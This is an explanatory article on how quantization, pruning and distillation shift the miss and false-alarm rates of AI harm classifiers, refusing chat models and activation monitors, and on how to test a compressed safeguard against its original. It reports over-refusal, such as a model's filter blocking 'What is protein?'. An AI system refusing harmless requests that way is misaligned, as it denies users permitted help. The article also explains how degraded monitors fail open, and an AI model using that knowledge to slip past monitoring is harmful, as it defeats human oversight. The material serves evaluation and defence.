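# How compression changes the errors of AI safety classifiers, refusals and monitors

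## Harm classifiers, refusals, monitors and three ways to shrink a model

Companies that run large language models put safety systems around them. Some label text as harmful or harmless, some monitor a model while it works, and the model itself has usually been trained to refuse certain requests. These safeguards use memory and computing time, so deployers often compress the models involved, making a version that is smaller or takes less computing to run but should behave like the original. The compressed version never behaves exactly the same, and in a safety system even a small difference can let a harmful request through or block a harmless user, while the usual summary scores may hardly change.

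### The safety systems

A harm classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a response. Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, introduced at Meta, is a language model with 7 billion parameters. It takes in a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and it outputs "safe" or "unsafe", plus the codes of any violated categories. Behind the word there is a number. A language model gives every candidate for its next word a raw score, the logit $z$, and the guard's harm score comes from the logits of the two words that matter, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out:

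$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a newer guard that gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) of a response, so the deployer can cut the response off midway.

A chat model can also refuse a harmful request itself. Its equivalent of a false alarm is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported that, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests gave no help with the harm, and the model refused none of the harmless requests. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions,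 99.53% of responses to harmful requests gave no help, and the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests. The weights were identical, so a few paragraphs of instructions reduced misses and slightly increased over-refusals. A refusal is text without a score, so a person or a grading model has to read the response to decide whether it is a refusal.

Monitors watch another model for misuse or misbehaviour. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the watched model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the watched model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The watched model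 computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Google DeepMind has put probes into its public Gemini models, drawing on the experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

Probes and text monitors often work in sequence. On Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes whatever it flags to a separate language model. Their combined verdicts determine whether to block the conversation.

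### Two errors and one threshold

A classifier or a probe produces a score, and the deployer chooses a threshold. Items that score at or above it get flagged. Suppose a team tests a classifier on 10,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful, and counts these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

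The 20 harmful prompts that passed are misses. They make up 10% of the harmful prompts, which is the false negative rate, or miss rate. The 98 harmless prompts that were flagged are false alarms. They make up 1% of the 9,800 harmless prompts, which is the false positive rate, or false-alarm rate. The operating point is the pair of error rates at the threshold in use. Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false alarms, and lowering it does the opposite.

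Most published evaluations reduce the table to one number. Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right, here 98.8%. It is a poor guide when harm is rare, since a classifier that flagged nothing would score 98.0%. F1, here 0.75, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful, 180 out of 278) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged, 180 out of 200). F1 leaves out the harmless prompts that passed.

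F1 depends on the operating point and on whose labels count as correct. The Qwen team at Alibaba built a guard with a middle label, "controversial", which the deployer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the largest version an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat test prompts. On Aegis, another set of test prompts, the same model scores higher in strict mode, with an F1 of 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode.

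AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the scores themselves and can't be worked out from the table. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. As Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but may push harmless prompts over the threshold. A system that drifts towards flagging more harmless items fails closed, and one that drifts towards missing more harm fails open. Shire and Kim use these terms only when the false-alarm rate has at least doubled or has fallen to half or less.

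Probability calibration is a separate property: whether a score means what it appears to mean. If a well-calibrated guard gives each of a hundred prompts a 0.8 chance of being harmful, about eighty of them are. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more. Liu and colleagues ran nine guards on twelve datasets and found errors above 10% on average even for the best of them. Most of the guards they plotted put the bulk of their predictions at 90 to 100% confidence. So a threshold of 0.5 on a guard's score does not reliably mean "more likely harmful than not", and a deployer who wants a 1% false-alarm rate has to find the threshold by counting. (Engineers also say "calibration" for that counting,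 and for collecting statistics before they compress a model. Those are different activities.)

### What the errors cost

A miss can give someone working help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the main dangers that Anthropic's extra safeguards on Claude Fable 5 address. False alarms are less dramatic but happen every day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when the model came out in June 2026, asking it "What is protein?" set off its safety filter and sent the user to a weaker model. Anthropic soon fixed that error. By August it had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Alfano and colleagues write that a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable.

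False alarms also create extra work for the people or systems that check flagged items. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, describe probes that use little compute to screen items and send suspicious ones to a slower second check, so each false alarm triggers an unnecessary check. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare harmful prompts are. If the classifier in the table, with its 10% miss rate and 1% false-alarm rate, screened a million prompts of which one in a thousand was harmful, it would flag 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. If compression raised the false-alarm rate to 2%, the number of flagged prompts would nearly double. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) also reports mostly false alarms, from a probe that monitored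 AI agents for calls that leaked information. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless control calls, 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks.

### Why deployers compress, and how

The most obvious reason to shrink a model is to save memory. Seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Speed matters too, because a guard that reads a prompt before the chat model answers makes the user wait. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Some guards also have to run on a phone. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, combined all three of the methods below to shrink a guard from 2.8 gigabytes to 0.44 for that purpose.

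**Quantization** stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits. Four bits can hold sixteen different values, so every weight has to move to the nearest of sixteen allowed levels. Fedorov and colleagues divide the weights into groups of 256 and round each weight $w$ by this rule:

$$Q(w) = s \times \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), -8, 7\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{7.5}$$

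The largest weight in the group determines the scale $s$, which is the distance between neighbouring levels. Clipping keeps the rounded number between −8 and 7, the sixteen whole numbers that four bits can represent.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.30, which makes $s$ 0.04. A weight of 0.13 becomes 0.13 / 0.04 = 3.25, which the model rounds to 3 and stores. When the model runs, it multiplies 3 by 0.04 and uses 0.12 as the weight. A weight of 0.015 rounds to zero. If the largest weight had been 1.50, $s$ would have been 0.20 and the same 0.13 would have become 0.20, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. Each error is small, but there are billions of them, and they add up in the final score. Sometimes they move an item's score across the threshold. An item that the original and compressed models decide differently is called a flip.

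Post-training quantization rounds a finished model without further training. Common methods include GPTQ and AWQ, which round only the weights, and SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests all three. Quantization-aware training rounds during training. The model computes its outputs with rounded weights, while the training procedure adjusts the unrounded ones. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its slope can't guide these adjustments, and the procedure usually computes slopes as if the rounding weren't there. Quantization-aware training produces new weights, which matters to anyone approving the model because its behaviour can then differ from the original's due to the training data as well as the rounding. One model can combine both approaches. Fedorov and colleagues used quantization-aware training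 for most layers and post-training quantization for the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers, after finding that rounding this layer without further training barely affected accuracy.

**Pruning** removes parts of the model. The finest pruning sets individual weights to zero. In 2:4 pruning, for instance, two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern that some chips can run faster. Coarser pruning deletes whole neurons or layers. To choose which ones to delete, Fedorov and colleagues ran training data through their model and measured how strongly each neuron fired on average and how much each layer changed the numbers passing through it. They cut the layers from 16 to 12 and the neurons in each layer's main block from 8,192 to 6,400. They also deleted the connections to all but about twenty of the roughly 128,000 output tokens. This would ruin a chat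 model, but a guard only needs "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and a few symbols.

**Distillation** trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training the student learns from labels: this prompt is unsafe, full stop. In distillation it learns from the teacher's output probabilities. If $t_k$ is the probability that the teacher gives to output $k$ and $s_k$ is the student's, training minimises the cross-entropy

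$$-\sum_k t_k \log s_k$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A borderline prompt that the teacher scores 0.7 unsafe and 0.3 safe pulls the student towards 0.7, where a label would have pulled it towards 1. The student therefore picks up some of the teacher's sense of which cases are close. It can pick up the teacher's mistakes in the same way. Distillation often follows pruning, as a repair: in the Llama Guard case the pruned and quantized model was the student, and a guard with 8 billion parameters was the teacher.

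### Which model gets compressed

Compression here means shrinking the model itself. It excludes prompt compression, which shortens the prompt to save tokens but leaves the model's weights unchanged. It also excludes fine-tuning a model on new data and replacing it with the next version, though some of the best measurements of drifting thresholds come from such updates.

In the first of two cases, the deployer compresses the safety system itself, for example by quantizing a guard model, distilling a text monitor into a smaller one, or pruning a chat model whose own refusals are the safeguard.

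In the second, the deployer compresses the monitored model but leaves the monitor alone. This is easy to overlook because nobody has changed the safety system. Duan describes the typical situation, in which a team trains a probe on a model's activations, later quantizes the model to serve it more cheaply, and keeps the old probe. The quantized model computes slightly different activations for the same prompt, so the probe's scores shift even though its weights and threshold are unchanged. Text-based systems are less exposed. A guard that reads only users' prompts gives the same verdicts whatever happens to the chat model, and a monitor that reads responses is affected only to the extent that compression changes what the model writes.

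Both cases can occur in one product. For example, a deployer might quantize a chat model, keep its old probe, and put a distilled guard in front. An error could then come from the chat model, the probe, or the guard.

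## How the error balance moves while accuracy holds

The invented classifier from earlier missed 20 of 200 harmful prompts and raised 98 false alarms. Suppose its compressed version flags 40 fewer prompts, 20 harmful and 20 harmless. That adds 20 misses and removes 20 false alarms, so accuracy stays at 98.8% and F1 falls only from 0.75 to 0.73. But the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, while the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.8%.

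Researchers have repeatedly found that compression can change many of a model's decisions with almost no change in its accuracy. There is less evidence that the changes within one class mostly go the same way.

### From rounded weights to a flipped decision

Compression moves every item's score a little, so whether an item's label flips depends on its decision margin, the distance between its score and the threshold. For a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" at a threshold of 0.5, the margin is the gap between the logits of the two words. Suppose the original model gives "unsafe" a logit of 4.1 and "safe" 3.8, a margin of 0.3. If rounding lowers the "unsafe" logit by 0.2 and raises the "safe" logit by 0.15, "safe" is now higher by 0.05 and the prompt passes. A prompt with a margin of 5 would keep its label under the same change.

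*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) states that, with any number of options, the runner-up overtakes the leader exactly when compression raises its logit relative to the leader's by more than the margin between them. If every logit moves by less than half that margin, the decision can't change.

To turn this condition into a probability, one has to assume something about the size of the movements. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, did so for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that a program can pick the better one. They treat quantization as random noise, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, added to the original margin $m$:

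$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An item on the boundary flips half the time, one with a margin of $\sigma$ flips about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of $2\sigma$ flips about 2% of the time.

Flips concentrate at small margins, as the formula predicts. In 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, between 89% and 100% of flips had margins below $2\sigma$. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) covers two language models that fill in many tokens in parallel. At margins below 0.1, 47% of decisions flipped in one model and 51% in the other. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), rounding image classifiers' weights to 6 bits changed 3.4% of all decisions but 16.9% of those near the boundary.

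The bell curve is a weaker part of the account. For reward models, the formula overestimated the flip rate in all 30 settings. For generative judges, which give their verdict as a word, it sometimes underestimated the rate, predicting 23.6% for one judge when the actual rate was 37.6%. Shewale and colleagues calculate a judge's margin from the logits of two verdict words. A guard's score comes from the same kind of comparison, so the formula may underestimate flips for guards too, though Shewale and colleagues did not test any.

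### A worked example: every score falls by 0.3

The two error rates depend on how many items of each class lie near the threshold and which way they move, so the number of flips alone doesn't determine them. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.326. The original classifier then raises false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts and catches 75% of harmful ones. The table shows how two simple kinds of damage change these results if the threshold stays the same and 1% of traffic is harmful.

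| | Original | Every score 0.3 lower | Harmless scores spread to deviation 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 0.43% | 2.6% |
| Harm caught | 75.0% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| AUROC | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The shift leaves AUROC unchanged, as any uniform shift does, and raises both accuracy and F1. Among 10,000 prompts, of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 harmful, it removes about 56 false alarms and adds about 10 misses. The compressed classifier misses 35 of every 100 harmful prompts, up from 25, but someone who compared only AUROC, accuracy and F1 would conclude that compression had improved it.

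Whether accuracy holds also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. If half the prompts were harmful, the same shift would lower accuracy from 87% to 82%. If about 5% were harmful, accuracy would be 97.8% before and after. If every score were instead 0.3 higher, the classifier would fail closed, catching 83.5% of harmful prompts and raising false alarms on 2.1% of harmless ones.

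The last column shows a different kind of damage, a wider spread of harmless scores. Adding independent random noise with a deviation of about 0.66 to each harmless score would spread them this much. Such noise raises as many scores as it lowers, but it still increases false alarms because more harmless prompts lie just below the threshold than just above it. In the original classifier, 1.1% of harmless prompts score within 0.3 below the threshold and 0.6% within 0.3 above. AUROC falls by one point, while false alarms rise to 2.6 times their original number.

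Compression can shift scores and spread them out at the same time. Researchers have tested a two-moment model on probes, tracking only the mean and spread of the scores. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 would completely undo the shift, but no threshold would restore both error rates after the scores spread out.

### Flips that cancel

The word "flip" in this sense comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with compressed versions on standard question sets and counted the answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The count left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which a classifier with only two labels can't make. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which stored weights in 8 bits and activations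 in 16, had negligible flips. When the team deleted layers or pruned weights, flips rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

Compression breaks and repairs answers in nearly equal numbers, even though a random disturbance should break more, since most of a good model's answers are right and a multiple-choice question has several wrong options. Dutta and colleagues found that this happens because the gap in probability between the model's top two options is smaller when the model is wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model, on a broad exam called MMLU, the gap was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Four-bit quantization accordingly changed 13.2% of its wrong answers and only 5.0% of its right ones. Wrong answers are fewer but change more often, and the two effects happen to roughly cancel.

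The errors don't always balance. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that picks one option from a fixed list, and a smaller version, Clef-flash. The table below shows their results for Clef and the results of Shewale and colleagues for the reward models. The letters are names of 4-bit formats.

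| Model and format | Decisions tested | Became wrong | Became right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef 27B, Q4_K_M | 31,275 | 436 | 430 | −0.02 |
| Clef 27B, NVFP4 | 31,275 | 762 | 560 | −0.65 |
| Reward model, Llama 1B, NF4 | 2,985 | 60 | 59 | −0.03 |
| Reward model, Qwen 0.6B, FP4 | 2,985 | 265 | 101 | −5.49 |

Some flips in a comparison like this have causes other than compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that up to 22 of 2,400 decisions changed when they restarted identical servers with the same model, while 84 to 139 changed when they switched to a 4-bit format on the same serving software. Compression can also occasionally reverse decisions with a large margin. On Clef-flash, the NVFP4 format reversed 11 of the 18,125 decisions in which the original model's confidence was at least 90%.

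All these counts sort flips by whether the answer got better or worse. The deployer of a safety system needs them sorted by class, and there is less evidence on that. In the closest test, Clef-flash sorts customers' requests into known intents and has to recognise "out-of-scope" requests, which fit none of them. Storing weights and activations in 8 bits lowered the share of out-of-scope requests that the model recognised by 0.66 points, while accuracy on ordinary requests held. The 4-bit versions flipped the answers to between 2.0% and 2.6% of out-of-scope requests, against 0.2% of ordinary ones, but those flips went both ways and the share recognised did not measurably fall. The one-sided loss therefore came from the milder compression, which a deployer could not have predicted from the number of bits.

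### Estimating flips from divergence

Reports on compressed models often leave out flips and give a divergence, a measure of how far the compressed model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. The two that matter here are total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives option $v$ probability $p_v$ and the compressed one gives it $q_v$, then

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_v - q_v|, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

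For a guard that chooses between two words, total variation is the change in the probability of "unsafe", so a move from 0.40 to 0.46 is a total variation of 0.06.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared these measures with flips in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models. A flip here is a change in the model's most likely next token. The flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore implies that roughly 2% of decisions changed. The ratio does not mathematically have to be near one. Felicio proves an upper limit on flips for a given total variation, and the copies reached a median of only 16% of it.

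KL divergence is harder to convert to flips, because it grows with the square of a small disturbance while flips grow in proportion to the disturbance. Flips therefore grow with the square root of KL, so quartering KL only halves them. In one family of models, quantization-aware training reduced KL to between 0.29 and 0.57 of its level under ordinary rounding, but flips only to between 0.55 and 0.77. The conversion factor also varies fourfold between models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of copies drawn from different models and texts. The copy with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. Within one model and one text, ranking by KL was correct for almost every pair.

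The study did not test distillation or fine-tuning in general, and it excluded an 8-bit floating-point format because the format's software produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs. It also counts changed tokens regardless of how they affect accuracy. At the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate, one pruning method lowered a small model's accuracy on school maths problems by 33.3 points, while another raised it by 4.8.

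Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the relation on a model closer to a harm classifier. The model, Laya, has 421 million parameters, and it reads a text and assigns a probability to each of several named options. When they rounded its weights, the ratio of flips to total variation was 0.92 on items like those in its training data, close to Felicio's, and 1.83 on exam questions unlike the training data. When they deleted layers, the ratio on familiar items fell to 0.07.

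Compression can lower a model's scores while leaving most of its top choices unchanged, which is a problem for anyone who uses a fixed threshold. Deleting the top eight of Laya's 28 layers changed its preferred option on only 2.5% of familiar items, but its average top probability fell to 36%. A system that acted only on scores above 0.9 would now seldom act, and a count of changed top options would hardly reveal it. Most published flip counts record the top option, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 on a two-way guard. They can't be applied to a threshold chosen for a 1% false-alarm rate, because a different share of items score near it.

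### Predicting flips from margins

A divergence gives a total. To find out which items will flip, several teams have started from the margin that the original model gives each item. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization shrinks margins in a roughly straight-line way:

$$m' \approx c\,m + b$$

with $c$ usually below one. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, the fitted shrinkage predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point.

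Khan and Tiwari fitted the same line to Laya with similar success, but it gave a different explanation. The slope $c$ stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so margins hardly shrank in proportion to their size. The offset $b$ fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, and the scatter around the line grew. The line still predicted the flip rate of unseen items to within 1.3 points at every bit width. It failed badly for deleted layers, predicting that 7.6% of items would flip when only 0.4% did. Khan and Tiwari define the margin as the lead of whichever option the original model preferred, so a negative offset means that these leads got smaller, not that answers drifted towards a particular label.

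Ranking items by margin works better than any formula for the flip rate. For 4-bit rounding in small groups of weights, the margin in the original model separated the items that flipped from the rest with an AUROC of 0.91. A deployer can compute margins from the original model without labels and see how much traffic lies close to the threshold. For Laya, 4% of familiar items had a margin below one, compared with 59% of the exam questions. The same 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on the familiar items and 21.4% on the exam questions.

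Small models tend to have more items near the boundary. In the Qwen reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, the share of comparisons within $2\sigma$ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion under one 4-bit format. But larger models don't always flip fewer decisions. In the NVFP4 format, the 27-billion-parameter Clef flipped 1,502 decisions, while the 9-billion-parameter Clef-flash flipped 1,426.

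### Which way the balance tips

Theory alone does not determine which way the error balance moves. In the worked example, independent noise would raise both error rates, because most harmless scores lie below the threshold and most harmful scores lie above it. If a classifier caught less than half of the harmful cases, the same noise would make it catch more. A uniform shift in scores lowers one error rate and raises the other, and the shift could go in either direction. Shrinking scores towards the threshold changes no classifications, while shrinking them towards another point moves some scores across the threshold towards that point.

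Measurements don't show a general rule either. In the models Felicio examined, compression lowered the margins of fragile tokens about as often as it raised them (the median share of downward changes was 0.504). This balance is over all tokens and can hide an imbalance in one class. Shewale and colleagues tested for one-sided effects by giving reward models one correct maths solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. Plain 4-bit rounding made 146 decisions worse and 54 better across four models of one family. The NF4 format made 73 worse and 35 better in the same family, but 13 worse and 41 better in a second family, so it made those models harder to fool.

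They also tested whether the average change in margins on an ordinary benchmark could predict the direction of the change on the persuasive solutions. The two directions matched in 15 of 19 cases, but the benchmark average fell in all 19, so always guessing "worse" would have scored the same. These are judgements about mathematics, and a guard may behave differently. Still, a team that has measured one model's drift on one kind of data has little basis for predicting the direction of drift on another kind.

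### Rare items

The concern that compression worsens performance on unusual cases predates large language models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers and found that overall accuracy held, but the pruned and unpruned networks disagreed on a narrow set of images in which atypical and badly labelled ones were over-represented. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), a follow-up, found that pruning disproportionately harmed performance on under-represented features, and that compression could amplify the original network's biases.

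The error balance may shift because of how engineers decide what to cut. A neuron that responds only to a rare kind of harm has a low average activation, however important it is for those few prompts, so a rule based on averages, like the one used to prune Llama Guard, would tend to delete it. This is conjecture, and Fedorov and colleagues did not report such a loss.

Later work on language models emphasises the original model's uncertainty more than the rarity of the input. Proskurina and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Khan and Tiwari, found that 4-bit quantization most affected the items on which the original model was already unsure. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of quantization methods at 3 to 4 bits and found that the errors of the two methods in a pair correlated at 0.82 on average across texts. Switching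 methods may therefore leave large errors on much the same inputs. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports a related pattern in AI agents that call software tools. When quantized agents chose a wrong tool name, they almost always repeated an error that the original sometimes made, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

Compression may hurt rare items mainly because models are unsure of them, which would explain the older results even if rarity itself had no effect. Under either explanation, the cases to check before approving a guard are harms with few training examples and prompts that the original model sometimes gets wrong. In a large test set, the guard's verdicts on a handful of such prompts can all change without noticeably affecting any overall figure.

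### What a student takes from its teacher

A student model can inherit its teacher's bias towards one label. If the teacher scores a certain kind of harmful prompt too low to flag, a student that closely reproduces the teacher's scores will also miss it.

A student can also acquire a bias that its teacher lacks, because it has less capacity and may fail to distinguish prompts that the teacher separates. When it has to give a group of prompts the same score, cross-entropy is lowest at the average of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives harmful prompts 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1, and the student can't distinguish ten of them. If one of the ten is harmful, the student learns 0.18 for all of them and, at a threshold of 0.5, misses the harmful one. If six are harmful, it learns 0.58 and flags all ten, including the four harmless ones. The teacher classifies every prompt correctly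 in both cases, and the proportion of harmful examples in the distillation data determines which error the student makes.

This follows from the loss function, but the size of the effect in real guards has to be measured. Khan and Tiwari show how unevenly a student can copy its teacher. They removed 12 of Laya's 28 layers, which changed 44% of decisions on familiar items. Training the shortened model to imitate the original reduced that to 9%, but the student still disagreed with its teacher on 45% of the unfamiliar exam questions. When they removed only eight layers, the same training raised the share of changed decisions on familiar items from 2.5% to 5.8%. They counted all disagreements together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student had come to favour some options over others.

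## Building the before-and-after test

The direct way to find out how compression changed a safety system's errors is to run the original and compressed models on the same items and count each kind of error. General quality scores can't replace this test. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports that some quantized models refused materially less reliably than they did before quantization, while their quality scores stayed acceptable.

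### Freezing the original

Before compressing anything, the team fixes every setting that could change a decision. Besides the weights and the threshold, these include the prompt template, the words that count as a verdict, the limit on output length and the version of the serving software. Changing any of them can flip decisions even without compression.

The team then runs the original model on every test item and stores the scores as well as the labels, so it can try other thresholds later without running the model again. It also restarts the server and runs the original a second time. Decisions that differ between these two runs are noise, so the compressed model's flips are evidence of a compression effect only if they clearly outnumber those differences.

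Next, the team runs the compressed model on the same items in the same set-up. A published error rate for the original can't replace a fresh run, because it comes from different items and often a different prompt. If a probe monitors the model being compressed, the team runs the same probe, with the same threshold, on the compressed model's activations.

### Three arms

The test compares the original model at its threshold, the compressed model at the same threshold, and the compressed model at a re-set threshold. To re-set the threshold, the team scores a separate set of harmless items with the compressed model and picks the lowest threshold that flags no larger a share of them than the original model flagged. The table shows this comparison for the two kinds of damage in the earlier worked example, where the original threshold was 2.326.

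| | Every score 0.3 lower: false alarms | Harm caught | Harmless scores spread to deviation 1.2: false alarms | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 75.0% |
| Compressed, old threshold | 0.43% | 64.6% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| Compressed, re-set threshold | 1.0% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 58% |

Comparing the first two rows shows what happens if the deployer swaps the models and changes nothing else. Comparing the first and last rows shows the damage that remains after the deployer resets the threshold. With the uniform shift, there is none. With the wider spread, the compressed model at the old threshold seems to have only a false-alarm problem, since it catches as much harm as before. But returning false alarms to 1% requires raising the threshold to 2.79, which lowers detection by 17 points.

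A reset threshold guarantees only the error rate it was chosen for. When Shire and Kim reset the thresholds of probes after model updates, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, but the probes caught between 35% and 72% of the harm.

Leaving out one arm of the test can reverse its conclusion. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) compared their own Polish harm classifier with an existing one, Bielik Guard. When they tuned their own model's thresholds but left Bielik Guard's at 0.5, their model led by 0.699 to 0.619 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for five harm categories. When they tuned both models' thresholds on the same items, Bielik Guard led by 0.782 to 0.712, although the test set was too small to be confident in either lead. Similarly, a compressed guard with retuned thresholds can appear to beat the original if nobody has retuned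 the original's thresholds.

A chat model's refusals have no score, so a test of refusals has only the first two arms.

### Choosing the items

The harmful items need category labels, because a large drop in one category can barely change the overall catch rate. Each category also needs enough items to give a usable error rate (a later section covers how many). *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the company Reflection that covers 14 categories. At one threshold, it caught 88.3% of grooming requests but only 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons. The test set had 1,479 harmful requests, 157 of them about chemical weapons. If compression halved the number of chemical weapons requests caught, from 96 to 48, the overall share of harmful requests caught would fall only from 78.6% to 75.3%.

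The difficulty of the test requests also affects the result. Reflection's test set sorts requests into clearly harmless, grey-area harmless, grey-area harmful and clearly harmful. Since flips concentrate near the threshold, the effects of compression should appear first in the grey areas. A test set of blatant requests could show almost no change.

If the guard protects a chat model, it also helps to record which harmful requests the chat model would answer, because the guard's misses do the most damage on those requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that four guards, taken together, caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones, depending on the category.

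The ordinary harmless items should come from the deployer's own traffic, because a false-alarm rate depends heavily on what counts as harmless. Górski and colleagues ran their classifier on four public benchmarks without changing its thresholds. It flagged between 10.2% and 85.5% of the items labeled negative in those benchmarks, but only 5.5% of genuinely safe text. The 85.5% rate was for profanity-filled social media posts that moderators had left up.

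The test needs a separate set of harmless items that sound harmful. The best known is XSTest, which *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses to check whether a guard reacts to alarming words in innocent contexts. In *Exstill* (2026), a vendor reports that its own guard flags 9.8% of the prompts in PHTest, a similar set. That is less than half the rate of a Qwen3Guard model, although the two guards' F1 scores on harmful content are within a point of each other. These sets expose a reliance on surface wording that might take months to notice in ordinary traffic. They do not measure the false-alarm rate that users will experience, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns against using deliberately difficult harmless cases to estimate it.

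The team should then break down the results on all of these sets by language, topic and phrasing. Bielik Guard caught 43.8% of Polish prompts that stated a harmful request plainly, but only 33.1% of those that wrapped the request in role-play or fiction. The classifier that Górski and colleagues trained on more prompts phrased as instructions dropped much less, from 58.6% to 55.1%. On a diagnostic set for hate speech, the same classifier was right on only 30% of hateful items that consisted of slurs, and on roughly half of the harmless ones that quoted hate to condemn it. An average over the whole set would hide both weaknesses, along with any worsening of either caused by compression.

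### Reporting harmful and harmless items apart

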